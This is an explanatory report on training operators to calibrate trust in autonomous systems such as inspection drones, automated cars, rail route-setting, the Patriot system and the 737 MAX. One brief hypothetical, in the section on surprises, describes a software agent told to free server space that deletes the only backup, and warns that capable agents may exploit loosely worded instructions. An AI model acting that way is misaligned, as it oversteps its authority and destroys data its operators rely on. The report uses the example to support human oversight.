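# Training operators to use autonomous systems safely and with justified trust

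## Trust, reliance and the operator's job

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step human commands. Drones, aircraft autopilots, self-driving features in cars, plant controllers and software agents all fit this description to some degree. Most still have an operator, a person who supervises, directs or works with the system and can intervene while it runs. Operator training covers what each control does, but the harder part is judgement, because the operator must keep deciding, often quickly and with partial information, whether to let the system continue.

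### How the job changes

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. A driver who switches it on stops working the accelerator and starts supervising the system. She watches whether the car slows when it should, and takes over if it doesn't.

The US Army has considered resupply convoys in which soldiers drive the lead truck and direct the unmanned trucks that follow. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites a RAND estimate that such a convoy would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. The soldiers in front don't steer the other trucks, but they need to know in advance what a follower will do when it meets an obstacle.

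In other plans, people and machines share a task. The US Air Force's Skyborg programme planned for cheap autonomous drones that fly ahead of a crewed fighter jet and carry sensors into places too dangerous for the pilot. The pilot and the drones then depend on each other.

In a 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that an operator's contribution matters more as control systems become more advanced, even though the automation wears down the operator's skill and vigilance. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) revisits her argument.

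The worked examples use an invented drone that flies along a bridge by itself, photographs the structure and flags possible defects. Two crew members supervise it and can stop it, fly it by hand or search the photographs themselves.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gives the most widely used definition of trust in machines, which is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, in which an operator lets a system act, or follows its advice, without taking over.

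Lee and See use a model from social psychology to distinguish trust from reliance. In it, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust comes early in this sequence and reliance at the end, so operators who trust a system may still not rely on it. They may have no time to engage it, or engaging it may take more effort than it saves. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance.

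Suppose one member of the hypothetical drone's crew trusts it but flies it by hand, because she has only one joint to check and programming a flight takes twenty minutes. Her colleague doubts the software, but he has 3,000 photographs to review at the end of a long shift, so he passes everything the drone did not flag. Anyone watching them work would wrongly conclude that he trusts the drone more than she does.

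A course can change operators' trust in a system without changing how much they rely on it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system brought people's confidence closer to its real reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. Walker and colleagues add that reliance also depends on whether the operator expects to be able to regain control, a factor they find missing from Lee and See's account. A driver with doubts about a car may still let it drive if she feels sure she can take the wheel back in time. Because only conduct can be observed directly, a trainer who wants to know what a course did has to look at reliance as well as ask about trust.

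Operators can rely on automation too much or too little. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley gave these errors their usual names, "misuse" for overreliance and "disuse" for neglect or underuse. An operator overrelies by going along with the system when it is wrong or unfit for the job, and underrelies by rejecting it or leaving it switched off when it would have done better. Lee and See give examples of both. After the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the equipment could have provided.

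Parasuraman and Riley trace underreliance mostly to false alarms, which multiply when designers choose an alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose the invented drone takes 1,000 photographs, of which 10 show a real defect. It catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound ones. The crew then receives about 59 flags, of which about 50 are false. After a few weeks, many people would stop reading the flags. They would still be worse off for ignoring them if they would find fewer than nine of the defects by eye.

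Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. Abuse encourages both misuse and disuse, and operators cannot fix it because they did not choose which tasks to automate.

### Calibrated trust

If trust guides reliance, even imperfectly, then a person's trust in the automation should match what the automation can do. Lee and See call this match calibration. Trust that exceeds the system's capability, or overtrust, leads towards misuse, and trust that falls short of it leads towards disuse. The aim is therefore never to maximise trust, although Walker and colleagues complain that some researchers on automated driving still try to. A good machine does not produce calibration by itself. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that if nobody understands a system, even a perfectly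 safe one, people will accept it blindly or reject it entirely.

Trust that is calibrated only on average is of little use, and Lee and See have two further terms that explain why. Resolution describes how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in what the system can do produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity describes whether trust varies with the particular function and the current conditions or just applies to the system as a whole. Suppose the invented drone finds 90 percent of cracks in dry concrete and 40 percent in wet, and half the cracks it encounters are in wet concrete. An operator who expects it to find 65 percent everywhere is right on average, but he underrates it on dry concrete and overrates it on wet.

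This is why Walker and colleagues want to measure a driver's experience by the number of distinct situations met rather than by hours or kilometres. A hundred uneventful flights along dry bridges would teach the drone's crew very little about wet bridges. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the situation at hand.

### What "justified" adds

An operator can also arrive at the right level of trust by accident. On the dry bridges, where the drone deserves a good deal of trust, two operators might both trust it to the right degree for different reasons. One trusts it because the display is crisp and the manufacturer is famous. The other has compared 200 of its results with hand inspections of similar bridges. On an ordinary day nobody could tell them apart. Then a software update makes the drone worse at finding thin cracks. The display and the manufacturer's reputation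 haven't changed, so the first operator has no reason to change his mind. The second will see the mismatches build up, provided she keeps comparing results with hand inspections.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trustworthiness here means the ability to meet a stated expectation, such as finding cracks above a certain width. If making the system better or worse at the job would not change the trust, the trust comes from something else, such as a polished interface, which is the paper's own example. Good interfaces and good models tend to occur together because a well-funded project can afford both, but the interface does not make the model accurate. A trustworthy system can therefore attract unwarranted trust, and its user may never suffer for it as long as nothing changes.

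The condition also suggests a procedure, which is to measure trust, change the system's real quality, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Jacovi and Miller admit that such research is underdeveloped, but they cite an experiment in which even data scientists, who understood some of the mathematics, developed unwarranted trust in models.

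They name two sources of warranted trust. An operator may understand how the system reaches its results and find the method sound, or may have evidence of how well it performs. That evidence is only as good as the evaluation that produced it. If the drone was tested only on dry concrete in summer, the test record gives its crew no grounds for trust in November.

The argument overlooks timing. Even if an operator's trust would respond to a change in the system, it may respond too late. An operator who had excellent reasons for last year's judgement can still miss a later update. Justified trust needs a supply of fresh evidence, or at least some signal that the old evidence no longer applies.

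Researchers do not agree on the vocabulary of trust. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and often found more than one definition for the same term. They call trust "justified" when a person's behaviour suits the system's trustworthiness, and say that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophers speak of "well-grounded" trust and put more weight on how it forms. The philosophers' sense is the useful one for training, because systems and conditions change after the course ends. In that sense, justified trust is calibrated trust based on good evidence about the system, not on luck or reputation.

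An operator's belief that their trust in a system is well calibrated is weak evidence that it is. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who judged their trust well matched to the system also reported relying on it more. Rehman did not measure how well the systems performed, and cautions that such self-assessments may differ from actual calibration. Establishing calibration requires comparing trust with independent evidence of the system's performance.

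That comparison is not always possible. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibration presupposes a known right answer and a settled problem, and that researchers have stretched the idea to medical, legal and financial decisions that have neither. The objection seems right, and it limits calibration to questions whose answers can be checked. A closer inspection can settle whether a weld has a crack, for example, but the decision to close the bridge also depends on traffic, money and tolerance for risk, and an operator's trust in the drone helps with only a small part of that decision.

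### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking a system less often than its risk of failure warrants. In their first week, the crew of the invented drone check a tenth of its unflagged photographs for missed defects. Six weeks later, with reports to write and a road closure to manage, they check none, although the drone misses defects as often as before. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Checking rarely would not be complacent if the drone missed only one defect in a million.

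Automation bias is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search for information. For example, a member of the drone's crew sees that the drone has not flagged a joint, so he does not open last year's inspection file, which is available to him and records a hairline crack there.

Two kinds of error follow. An omission error is missing a problem because the system gave no alert. For example, the drone photographs a cracked weld in deep shadow but raises no flag, and the crew passes the weld as sound. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation. For example, the drone flags a rust stain as a crack, and the crew orders a repair even though the close-up plainly shows a stain. Pilots make both kinds of error. Konaev and colleagues describe a simulator study in which all 25 pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning that no other instrument supported.

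The boundary between automation bias and complacency is not firm. Konaev and colleagues treat both errors as forms of automation bias. In a 2015 experiment, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues linked wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency (*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*). Complacency is a habit, so a crew can be complacent for months without making an omission error, until the drone misses something that matters.

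### What training has to change

Konaev and colleagues report evidence that training reduces complacency, because operators learn how reliable the system normally is, but also evidence that it increases overreliance, because familiarity makes them less alert. Their most serious example involves the Patriot, a highly automated US missile defence system. On 2 April 2003, over Iraq, it classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to ready while the system was in its automatic engagement mode, and seconds later it fired and killed the pilot. Investigators blamed the incident in part on "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". The operators' training had given them too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from hostile missiles, and exercises had reinforced a culture of relying on the system.

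A course should teach operators to rely on the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong, not just raise or lower their reliance across the board. A course full of warnings might well make them more sceptical, but it could also make them rely less on the system when it is right. Two imaginary courses can illustrate the difference, using a better-tuned version of the invented drone that raises 100 flags, 80 of them right and 20 wrong.

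| | Right flags accepted (of 80) | Wrong flags accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72 | 16 | 76 |
| After a course of general warnings | 56 | 12 | 64 |
| After a course on when the drone fails | 72 | 6 | 86 |

The warnings reduce the number of wrong flags that operators accept from 16 to 12, but operators also reject 16 right flags they would have accepted before. They have become more suspicious of all flags, with acceptance falling by 20 percentage points for right and wrong ones alike, and the crew makes worse decisions than it did before the course. An evaluation that counted only commission errors would rate the course a success.

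## Deciding what operators must know

The better of the two imaginary courses taught operators when the drone fails. To write such a course, a trainer must work out which failures matter, how an operator could notice each one and what the operator should then do. Laws and official policies are a natural place to start, because some employers must follow them whatever else they teach.

### What the rules require

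The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It requires each military service to certify that its operators have been trained in each system's capabilities and in the doctrine and tactics for using it. The service must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand how the system works and what its limits are in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.

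Before a new autonomous weapon is fielded, three senior officials must verify that demonstrations have shown that its interface, doctrine and operator training allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack. Missile defences such as the Patriot seem to be exempt on these grounds, but their operators must still be trained and certified.

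The Department of Defense sets no syllabus, number of hours or test for operators. Read literally, the certificate confirms that operators have had the training, and a service could issue it without checking what each of them learned. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the hypothetical inspection drone even if army engineers flew it.

The 2023 text was still current in mid-August 2026, according to *DoW Issuances*, the official list of the renamed Department of War. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) had already ordered that the text be updated within 90 days of 5 June and reviewed every year. According to Edwards's *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026), the memorandum also calls for a curriculum for national security staff on the capabilities, limitations and uses of AI. A September memo on counter-drone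 systems makes training one of the conditions for counting a delivered system as a success, according to Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

The original 2024 text of the European Union's AI Act is broader. Article 4 requires organisations that provide or use AI to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have sufficient "AI literacy". For systems classed as high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, disregard its output and stop it. It also names automation bias as something overseers should stay aware of. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not specify how much competence is necessary or how anyone should prove it.

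The 2018 version of California's rules for testing automated vehicles on public roads is closer to a syllabus. Test drivers must learn the system's capabilities and limits, practise behind the wheel with an experienced driver and train in defensive driving. The manufacturer still designs the course, and the rules set no minimum number of hours.

Some of this vagueness is sensible. A single directive that covers both homing missiles and robotic vehicles cannot list the limits of each, and a fixed number of training hours would measure attendance rather than competence. But a regulator could demand proof of competence without writing the syllabus, for example by requiring operators to recognise a system's known failures in a simulator. Currently, the trainer has to decide what "capabilities and limitations" means for a particular machine and how much of it an operator needs to know.

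### Three kinds of knowledge

Airlines had to decide what operators must know decades before carmakers did. As cockpits became more automated, they first responded with longer manuals. The Boeing 727-200 manual of 1970 had 342 pages, a typical Boeing 757 manual of 1983 had 1,500, and by 2019 the Airbus A320 manual had roughly 2,700. Nobody could expect pilots to remember all that. Researchers began to study the mistakes pilots made, and training came to cover the automation, the pilots themselves and how the job of flying had changed.

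In 2019 two human-factors researchers, one at NASA and one at the University of California, San Diego, adapted this scheme for drivers of partially automated cars, who must supervise the car throughout the journey. Their proposed minimum standard has 11 items on the automation, 10 on the driver and 5 on the driving task, for a total of 26.

A driver first needs to know which functions the car has and what each one does. The names don't reliably show this, since a "lane-keeping" system may steer continuously, push the car back only when it strays, or only sound a warning. A driver who expects continuous steering but has only the warning may let go of the wheel and leave the lane. McDonald and colleagues found in 2018 that, for some functions, a fifth of drivers did not know whether their own car had them.

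Drivers also need to understand modes, the system states that determine which functions it performs and how it responds. Adaptive cruise control may be unavailable to start below one speed and switch off below another, and a driver who misses the switch-off may still expect the car to brake. Few drivers will remember the exact speeds, but they can learn that such changes happen without their command and that the small display of active functions is often their only view of what the automation is doing.

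Some limits appear in the owner's manual, such as a height below which the car may fail to detect a pedestrian. Others depend on how a situation unfolds. Suppose the car in front swerves around a stopped vehicle. The cruise control was tracking the car that swerved, so it needs time to identify what is now ahead and may not have enough left to brake. Drivers also learn from the standard that even the engineers don't know some of the limits.

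Knowing about the sensors helps a driver anticipate failures that the car may not warn about. Mud can block a radar unit behind the grille, a mattress on the roof can block a camera, and a bumper sticker can cover a rear sensor. A software update can also change how the car behaves, so what a driver knows may go out of date.

By this standard, operators do not need to know most of the engineering. The two researchers once had to draw aircraft systems from memory, component by component, and doubted that it helped. They prefer "actionable" knowledge, which helps an operator make sense of behaviour they have never seen and choose what to do next. For example, if the cruise control cuts out after a muddy lane, a driver who knows where the radar is can stop and wipe it. Knowing the radar's operating frequency would not change what she does. Trainers can use this test to decide what to cut as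 well as what to add.

The items about drivers mostly concern attention and overconfidence. Vigilance drops within about 15 to 20 minutes, and it tends to fall further when a machine has control. People also come to use warning systems as their main way of noticing trouble. In 1988 an airline crew, chatting before take-off, forgot to set the wing flaps. The system that should have warned them was not working, and 14 people died. The crew had made an omission error, which they could have prevented by checking the flaps themselves.

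Drivers tend to overestimate how fast they can take over. A person who expects one signal and has one response ready can react quickly. A driver who looks up from a phone to find a stopped lorry takes longer, because they have to grasp what is happening and then choose between braking and steering. People judge both times poorly, so the two researchers want courses to teach the difference between them.

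Just telling people about these weaknesses may achieve little. The researchers concede that reminders about attention have a poor record, although they point to gains in military and aviation training. The knowledge probably helps more when it gives people a reason to follow a procedure. If the drone's crew know that attention fades after about 20 minutes, they have a reason to swap tasks every 20 minutes instead of relying on willpower.

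Drivers need to know that they remain responsible for the car and that they should use an automated function because it helps, not just because it is available. The standard uses a scheme that Degani and Wiener devised for pilots in 1994. Each operator should have a philosophy (reasons for using the automation), policies (when to use it) and procedures (what to do while it runs).

A sensible policy for drivers is to leave motorway automation off when they are drowsy, even if they think it is safer than their own driving. They still have to supervise it, and it will make them less attentive. A procedure can be as simple as resting one's feet in a fixed place. In 2018 Loeb and colleagues found that drivers using motorway automation tended to move their feet away from the brake pedal, and sometimes underneath it.

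The standard would have drivers learn ideas that apply to most cars, because people rent and borrow cars whose buttons they have never seen. The same approach seems right for drone crews who change equipment, although they would still need to learn each machine's limits.

The list draws on many studies of pilots and drivers, but it was published without a trial showing that learning all 26 items makes drivers safer. The training experiments it cites tested much simpler advice, and the airline accident record it relies on could have other explanations. The list is best used as a checklist of topics from which trainers select those that matter for their system.

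### Understanding and trust on the railway

Teaching people how a system works may also change how much they trust it. Most experiments on trust in automation use simulations, often with students, but Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched 21 experienced British rail signallers at their normal work. The signallers supervised Automated Route Setting, which sets the paths of trains from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. It does not show in advance which route it will set, so signallers must predict what it will do and decide whether to set a route themselves.

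During 24 sessions of 90 minutes, a researcher recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds. Signallers spent an average of 9 percent of the time intervening, but individuals ranged from 1 to 19 percent. Those at the same workstation differed widely even though they faced nearly the same traffic. The signallers then rated 19 statements about the system.

People who intervened least trusted the system more than those who intervened most, and were more likely to agree that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ significantly. Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in safety-critical workplaces, where the equipment already works well and the staff are highly trained.

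The study is too small to establish that. The comparison of low and high intervention involved about 13 people. Comparing 19 statements across three kinds of activity gives 57 tests. Nine looked significant, and about three would by chance alone, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern but could explain parts of it.

A more serious problem for trainers is that the signallers rated their own understanding, which nobody tested. The low-intervention group was also more likely to agree that the system gives explicit information on its intended actions, although the system does not reveal the route it is about to set. Some of the difference in rated understanding may therefore reflect general goodwill towards the system. It is also possible that signallers come to feel they understand the system because they leave it alone, rather than the reverse.

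Even if understanding increases trust, the study cannot show that the extra trust was justified, because it did not record whether each intervention improved the flow of trains. Signallers who spent the most time on other things, such as conversation or reading, were more likely to be confident in a routing decision they were unsure about. Balfe and colleagues warn that this could be relevant to complacency. A course should therefore check understanding by asking for predictions. For example, a trainer could show a signaller two late trains approaching a junction, ask which one the system will send first, and compare the answer with what the system does.

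### A function missing from the manual

The pilots of the first Boeing 737 MAX aircraft could not predict how one of its functions would behave, because they did not know it existed. Boeing had left it out of their manuals and training. The function was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on only one such sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

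Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 final report that the lack of guidance on MCAS had made it harder for crews to respond properly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted movement as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault with a memorised drill that ends in switching off the electric trim. But rather than running continuously, MCAS stopped when a pilot trimmed against it and could start again five seconds later. The crew also had several other warnings to handle at the same time, and the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing for neglecting this complication.

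The part of this knowledge that pilots could act on would have fitted into a few lines. They needed to know that the function existed, that one bad sensor could trigger it, that it would activate again after each correction, and that the cut-out switches would stop it.

Even so, the missing lines do not explain everything. The day before the crash, another crew flying the same aircraft had the same fault and stopped it with the cut-out switches, without knowing about MCAS. In November 2018 Boeing and the US aviation regulator told airlines how to deal with the fault, but Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed the following March, killing 157 people. According to the preliminary Ethiopian report, that crew used the switches but then could not trim the aircraft by hand. Crews often need to know about a function to handle it well, but they may also need practice, and a dangerous design needs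 changing. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors, and the regulator required simulator training before pilots flew the MAX again.

### When a surprise may be right

MCAS followed a fixed rule, so engineers could have told pilots exactly when it would act. Newer systems may find solutions that their designers did not specify. A test pilot writing in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, describes the problem this creates in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing autonomous aircraft to work alongside crewed fighters. Pilots have learned to treat surprising behaviour as a malfunction, but the software agent that flies these aircraft can do something both unexpected and correct. Operators who stop it whenever it surprises them will lose much of its value.

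Suppose an agent is patrolling a rectangular area and one corner becomes unavailable. A human pilot would probably follow the new boundary, but the agent may cut across the corner to cover more ground. The operator then has to judge, perhaps during a fight, whether the agent has found a better route or made an error.

The same pilot was unpleasantly surprised on the first live flight of one of these aircraft under the autonomy software. The agent had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside a marked area and work out which way to turn to stay there, but it made an inappropriate turn. The pilot, who was there to take over if necessary, commanded a preplanned heading to reduce the risk of a collision.

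The War on the Rocks article proposes an "agent manual" that would apply to any aircraft using the same control software. It would classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent, because tasks that are hard for people may not be hard for the agent, and vice versa. A pilot with 20 years in one role might struggle to switch to another. An agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt easily to a bombing mission in another rectangle, yet struggle to support ground troops inside an irregular area. Before a flight, operators would compare the inputs they expect that day with those in the agent's training. They would estimate risk as a probability, based partly on how much attention the operator can spare.

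The Air Force already has manuals that cover a single mission, such as flight testing, across many types of aircraft, so the format is realistic. The pilot argues that Directive 3000.09 should not contain such detail and that a general instruction to expect the unexpected would be too vague to help. But advice to judge surprises on their merits may be almost as vague for someone with three seconds to decide. The proposal is also based on one pilot's experience, and probabilities from past tests may not apply against an enemy who changes tactics.

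The first flight suggests a more practical rule. The turn risked a collision, so the pilot did not have to diagnose it before acting. An operator can ask first whether the system is still within its set boundaries, and then whether it could do serious or irreversible harm before anyone works out what it is doing. If it is within its boundaries and there is time to investigate safely, she can let it continue and find out whether the surprising action serves the task. Otherwise she should stop it, even though she will sometimes stop a useful action.

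Suppose the invented drone starts its inspection at the far end of the bridge, although it has always started at the near end. It may have chosen this order to have a tailwind on the return flight. If the route is clear, the crew can keep watching and ask why later. If the drone heads over an open railway line to get a better angle on a joint, they should stop it at once, because it doesn't have permission to fly there.

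The same question of authority applies to software agents. An agent asked to free space on a server might delete the only backup, and someone who checked only the free space would call that a success. The operator needs to know which files the agent can reach, which actions it may take without asking, and which actions are irreversible. Knowing how capable the agent is does not answer these questions, and a more capable agent may find more ways around a loosely worded instruction.

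### Teaching limits that nobody can list

If even the engineers do not know every limit, a course cannot promise operators a complete list, but it can teach them which conditions the evidence covers. A manufacturer that has tested a drone in winds of up to 10 metres per second has good grounds for claims about how it behaves up to that speed. The drone may also fly well at 14 metres per second, but those tests are not enough to support that claim. Operating limits are the conditions in which the designers built and tested the system to work, and operators should treat its behaviour outside them as unknown.

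Operators can also learn which sensors and methods the system depends on, which helps them in situations that the manual does not mention. The crew of the invented drone may never have heard of a failure caused by fresh reflective paint. But if they know that the drone finds cracks by looking for thin dark lines in photographs, they can guess that glare might hide a crack and that a cable's shadow might look like one. They can then check a few photographs by eye before relying on the rest.

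The crew also need a fallback they can use without diagnosing the problem, such as flying clear of the bridge by hand. They should know how long it takes and when it stops being safe. Without such a fallback, knowing more about the system may not help them.

This approach can make operators too cautious. There is always something new on a bridge, and an operator who stops each time will rely on the system too little. The amount of caution should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Letting the drone photograph an unusual surface carries little risk if somebody checks the pictures afterwards, but letting it fly close to traffic in wind it hasn't been tested in could kill someone.

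### Six failures of the inspection drone

The crew's trainer can now build a list for the invented drone, starting with three documents, also invented. The operating limits allow daylight flights over dry surfaces in winds of up to 10 metres per second, with a clean lens and a satellite signal. The test results show that the drone finds 90 percent of cracks in dry concrete and 40 percent in wet, and that it flags 5 percent of photographs of sound concrete. In the hazard analysis, engineers list the ways the drone could cause harm, including drifting into the bridge, labelling a photograph with the wrong joint, and leaving inspection mode in a gust of wind.

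She asks what would happen if each condition in the operating limits no longer held. She looks for both kinds of error in the test results. For each hazard, she asks what the crew would see before any harm occurred. Many entries lead to the same problem, so she groups them into six types by what the crew would have to do.

| Failure | Where it appears in the documents | Cue | Operator's response |
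|---|---|---|---|
| Missed defect | Test results for wet concrete | Damp or shaded surface; an older report of a crack where the drone flags nothing | Search those photographs by eye, and inspect by hand if they are unclear |
| False defect | Test results for sound concrete | The mark looks like a stain or shadow, or vanishes from another angle | Compare a second photograph before ordering a repair |
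| Lost position | Satellite signal; hazards of drift and wrong labels | The map position freezes or jumps while the video moves smoothly | Take over, fly clear by hand, and repeat photographs since the last confirmed position |
| Obscured camera | Clean lens | The same blur in the same part of successive photographs; a sudden fall in flags | Land, clean the lens, photograph a known crack, and repeat the affected section |
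| Unannounced mode change | Hazard of leaving inspection mode | The mode label changes without an alarm; the count of analysed photographs stops rising | Pause, restore inspection mode, and repeat the gap |
| Behaviour altered by an update | Version number on the test results | A new version number; different results on a fixed set of old photographs | Suspend reliance on the old accuracy figures and retest before the next job |

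A missed defect is the hardest of the six to teach, because the drone gives no sign of it and the crew have to judge from the conditions when one is likely. Suppose a flight produces 1,000 photographs, 300 of them of wet concrete, with five cracks in the wet concrete and five in the dry. On average, the drone misses 3 of the wet cracks and 0.5 of the dry ones. If the crew have time to search 300 photographs and choose them at random, they can expect to find about one of the missed cracks, assuming they recognise every crack they look at. If they know that the drone misses more cracks in wet concrete, they can search the 300 wet photographs instead and expect to find three.

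False defects can lead to the opposite mistake, because a crew who know only that most flags are wrong may stop reading them. To prevent this, the trainer has to teach them what a stain looks like in a close-up and how to compare two angles, so that they can reject a particular flag for a good reason.

If the drone loses its position, the crew must take over and fly it clear by hand, using the video and their own view of the structure. Choosing this response requires knowing how the drone works. Pressing "hold", the obvious response, may let the drone drift into the bridge, because the drone hovers using the same position estimate that has just failed. A trainer who did not know this might teach the crew to press the button. The photographs also need checking afterwards, because a sharp picture of a cracked weld could be labelled with the number of the weld next to it.

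A dirty lens can stop the drone from flagging defects, and the crew may conclude that they have reached a sound part of the bridge. The trainer can show them a series of photographs with a water drop in one corner and ask at which picture they would have landed the drone. Before they resume, they can use the known crack in the table to confirm that the drone can detect defects again.

The mode change needs a decision about design as well as training. In the invented drone, a strong gust switches the system from inspection mode to a stabilising mode, in which it keeps taking photographs but stops analysing them. The crew's only direct warning is a change in the label on the screen, which they can learn to read aloud after every gust. If the label did not change, the trainer should report the problem to the manufacturer, because training cannot help a crew notice a cue that does not exist.

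When the drone's software is updated, the crew need to know that the earlier accuracy figures apply only to the old version. They can test the new version on 200 old photographs in which inspectors have already confirmed every defect. If it finds fewer thin cracks than the old version did, the crew should search for thin cracks by eye until someone has retested the drone and revised the training course.

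The list covers the automation, but the crew's own limits also affect each response. Before every flight they should agree who watches the aircraft and who watches the photographs, since one person cannot do both well. They should also agree that either of them may stop the flight without asking, and set in advance the wind speed at which they will land, because they will be tempted to continue when only two spans are left to photograph.

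## Explaining the system before first use

The cheapest way to teach a crew about failures like these six is to explain them in a manual, briefing, video or classroom course, which an employer can give to a thousand operators almost as easily as to ten. Researchers have tested all of these methods, mostly on drivers and doctors. Some checked only what people knew afterwards, while others asked how much they trusted the system or watched what they did with it. A course can do well on one measure and badly on another.

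### Describing the faults honestly

A 2013 experiment by Beggiato and Krems shows how much a first description can matter. They gave each of 51 drivers one of three descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control. The correct description named the problems drivers would meet in the simulator, the idealised one left them out, and the overcritical one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of motorway three times within six weeks.

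Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports results for knowledge, stated trust and behaviour. He measured behaviour by giving drivers a visual task to work on throughout each drive. A driver who expects the cruise control to fail should set the task aside and watch the road, so a drop in completed tasks suggests that the driver anticipated the failure.

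Drivers given a short, correct description of the system cut back on the task when a risky situation arose. Those given an idealised description did so only after experiencing a failure in that kind of situation once.

Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, even though they met the same failures as everyone else. Among drivers given the overcritical account, it started lower and then rose in the same way. Among drivers given the idealised account, it fell over the three drives and did not recover, so carmakers that try to win trust by hiding a system's faults will probably lose drivers' trust.

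But rising trust may or may not be calibrated. The cruise control was no better on the third drive than on the first, and the experiment had no independent standard for how much trust the system deserved. The task results are more useful to a trainer, because they show that drivers became careful where the system was weak.

The caution that drivers gain from reading about a system's limits can wear off. Drivers who had read about problems that never occurred soon stopped taking them into account, and were less watchful by the second drive. Similarly, 15 drivers read the manual for a car with cruise control and then drove it on real roads, along the same route, ten times in two months. They tended to forget limits they had read about but never encountered. Their learning and trust followed the "power law of learning", in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional improvement,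 so most of the gain comes early. Both levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours.

In this case the cruise control really had those limits, so forgetting them was dangerous. Experience is least likely to remind drivers of rare failures, which may be the ones that matter most. The dissertation sensibly recommends periodic reminders, perhaps on the car's display, but neither experiment tested them.

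### Manuals, tutorials and videos

*User Education in Automated Driving* (Forster, Hergeth and colleagues, 2019) compared two formats for explaining a system to drivers, a manual and an interactive tutorial. The simulated car had a Level 2 function, which the driver must supervise throughout, and a Level 3 function, which lets her look away until the car signals her to take over. Eight drivers received only general information, eight read the manual, and eight worked through the tutorial, which included questions about particular situations and mixed true and false information.

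The experiment measured knowledge and behaviour but not trust. Both the manual and the tutorial improved knowledge. For example, drivers used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with the true statement that the Level 3 function worked only below a certain speed. The average rating was 4.0 among drivers given general information, 6.3 after the manual and 6.1 after the tutorial.

Next, the drivers switched between levels in the simulator, and an experimenter rated how well they did so, from 1 (quick and smooth) to 5 (needed help).

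| Switch | General information | Manual | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving to Level 2 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Manual driving to Level 3 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Level 2 to Level 3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Level 3 to Level 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The manual worked better for one change of automation level and the tutorial for another, but groups of eight are too small to show which format is better overall. Neither helped with the change from Level 3 to Level 2, when the driver has to start supervising again. A mistake there arguably matters most, because a driver who thinks she is still in Level 3 may keep looking at her phone.

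Video can show drivers the road conditions that a manual only lists. Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?*, taught drivers when it was safe to switch on a car's automation. Some read a manual, and others also took online training that covered the same content with video clips, questions and feedback. Drivers who took the online training improved their mental models (their understanding of what the system does, when and why) more than those who only read the manual. The study tested drivers' knowledge rather than their driving, and gave them unlimited time to answer.

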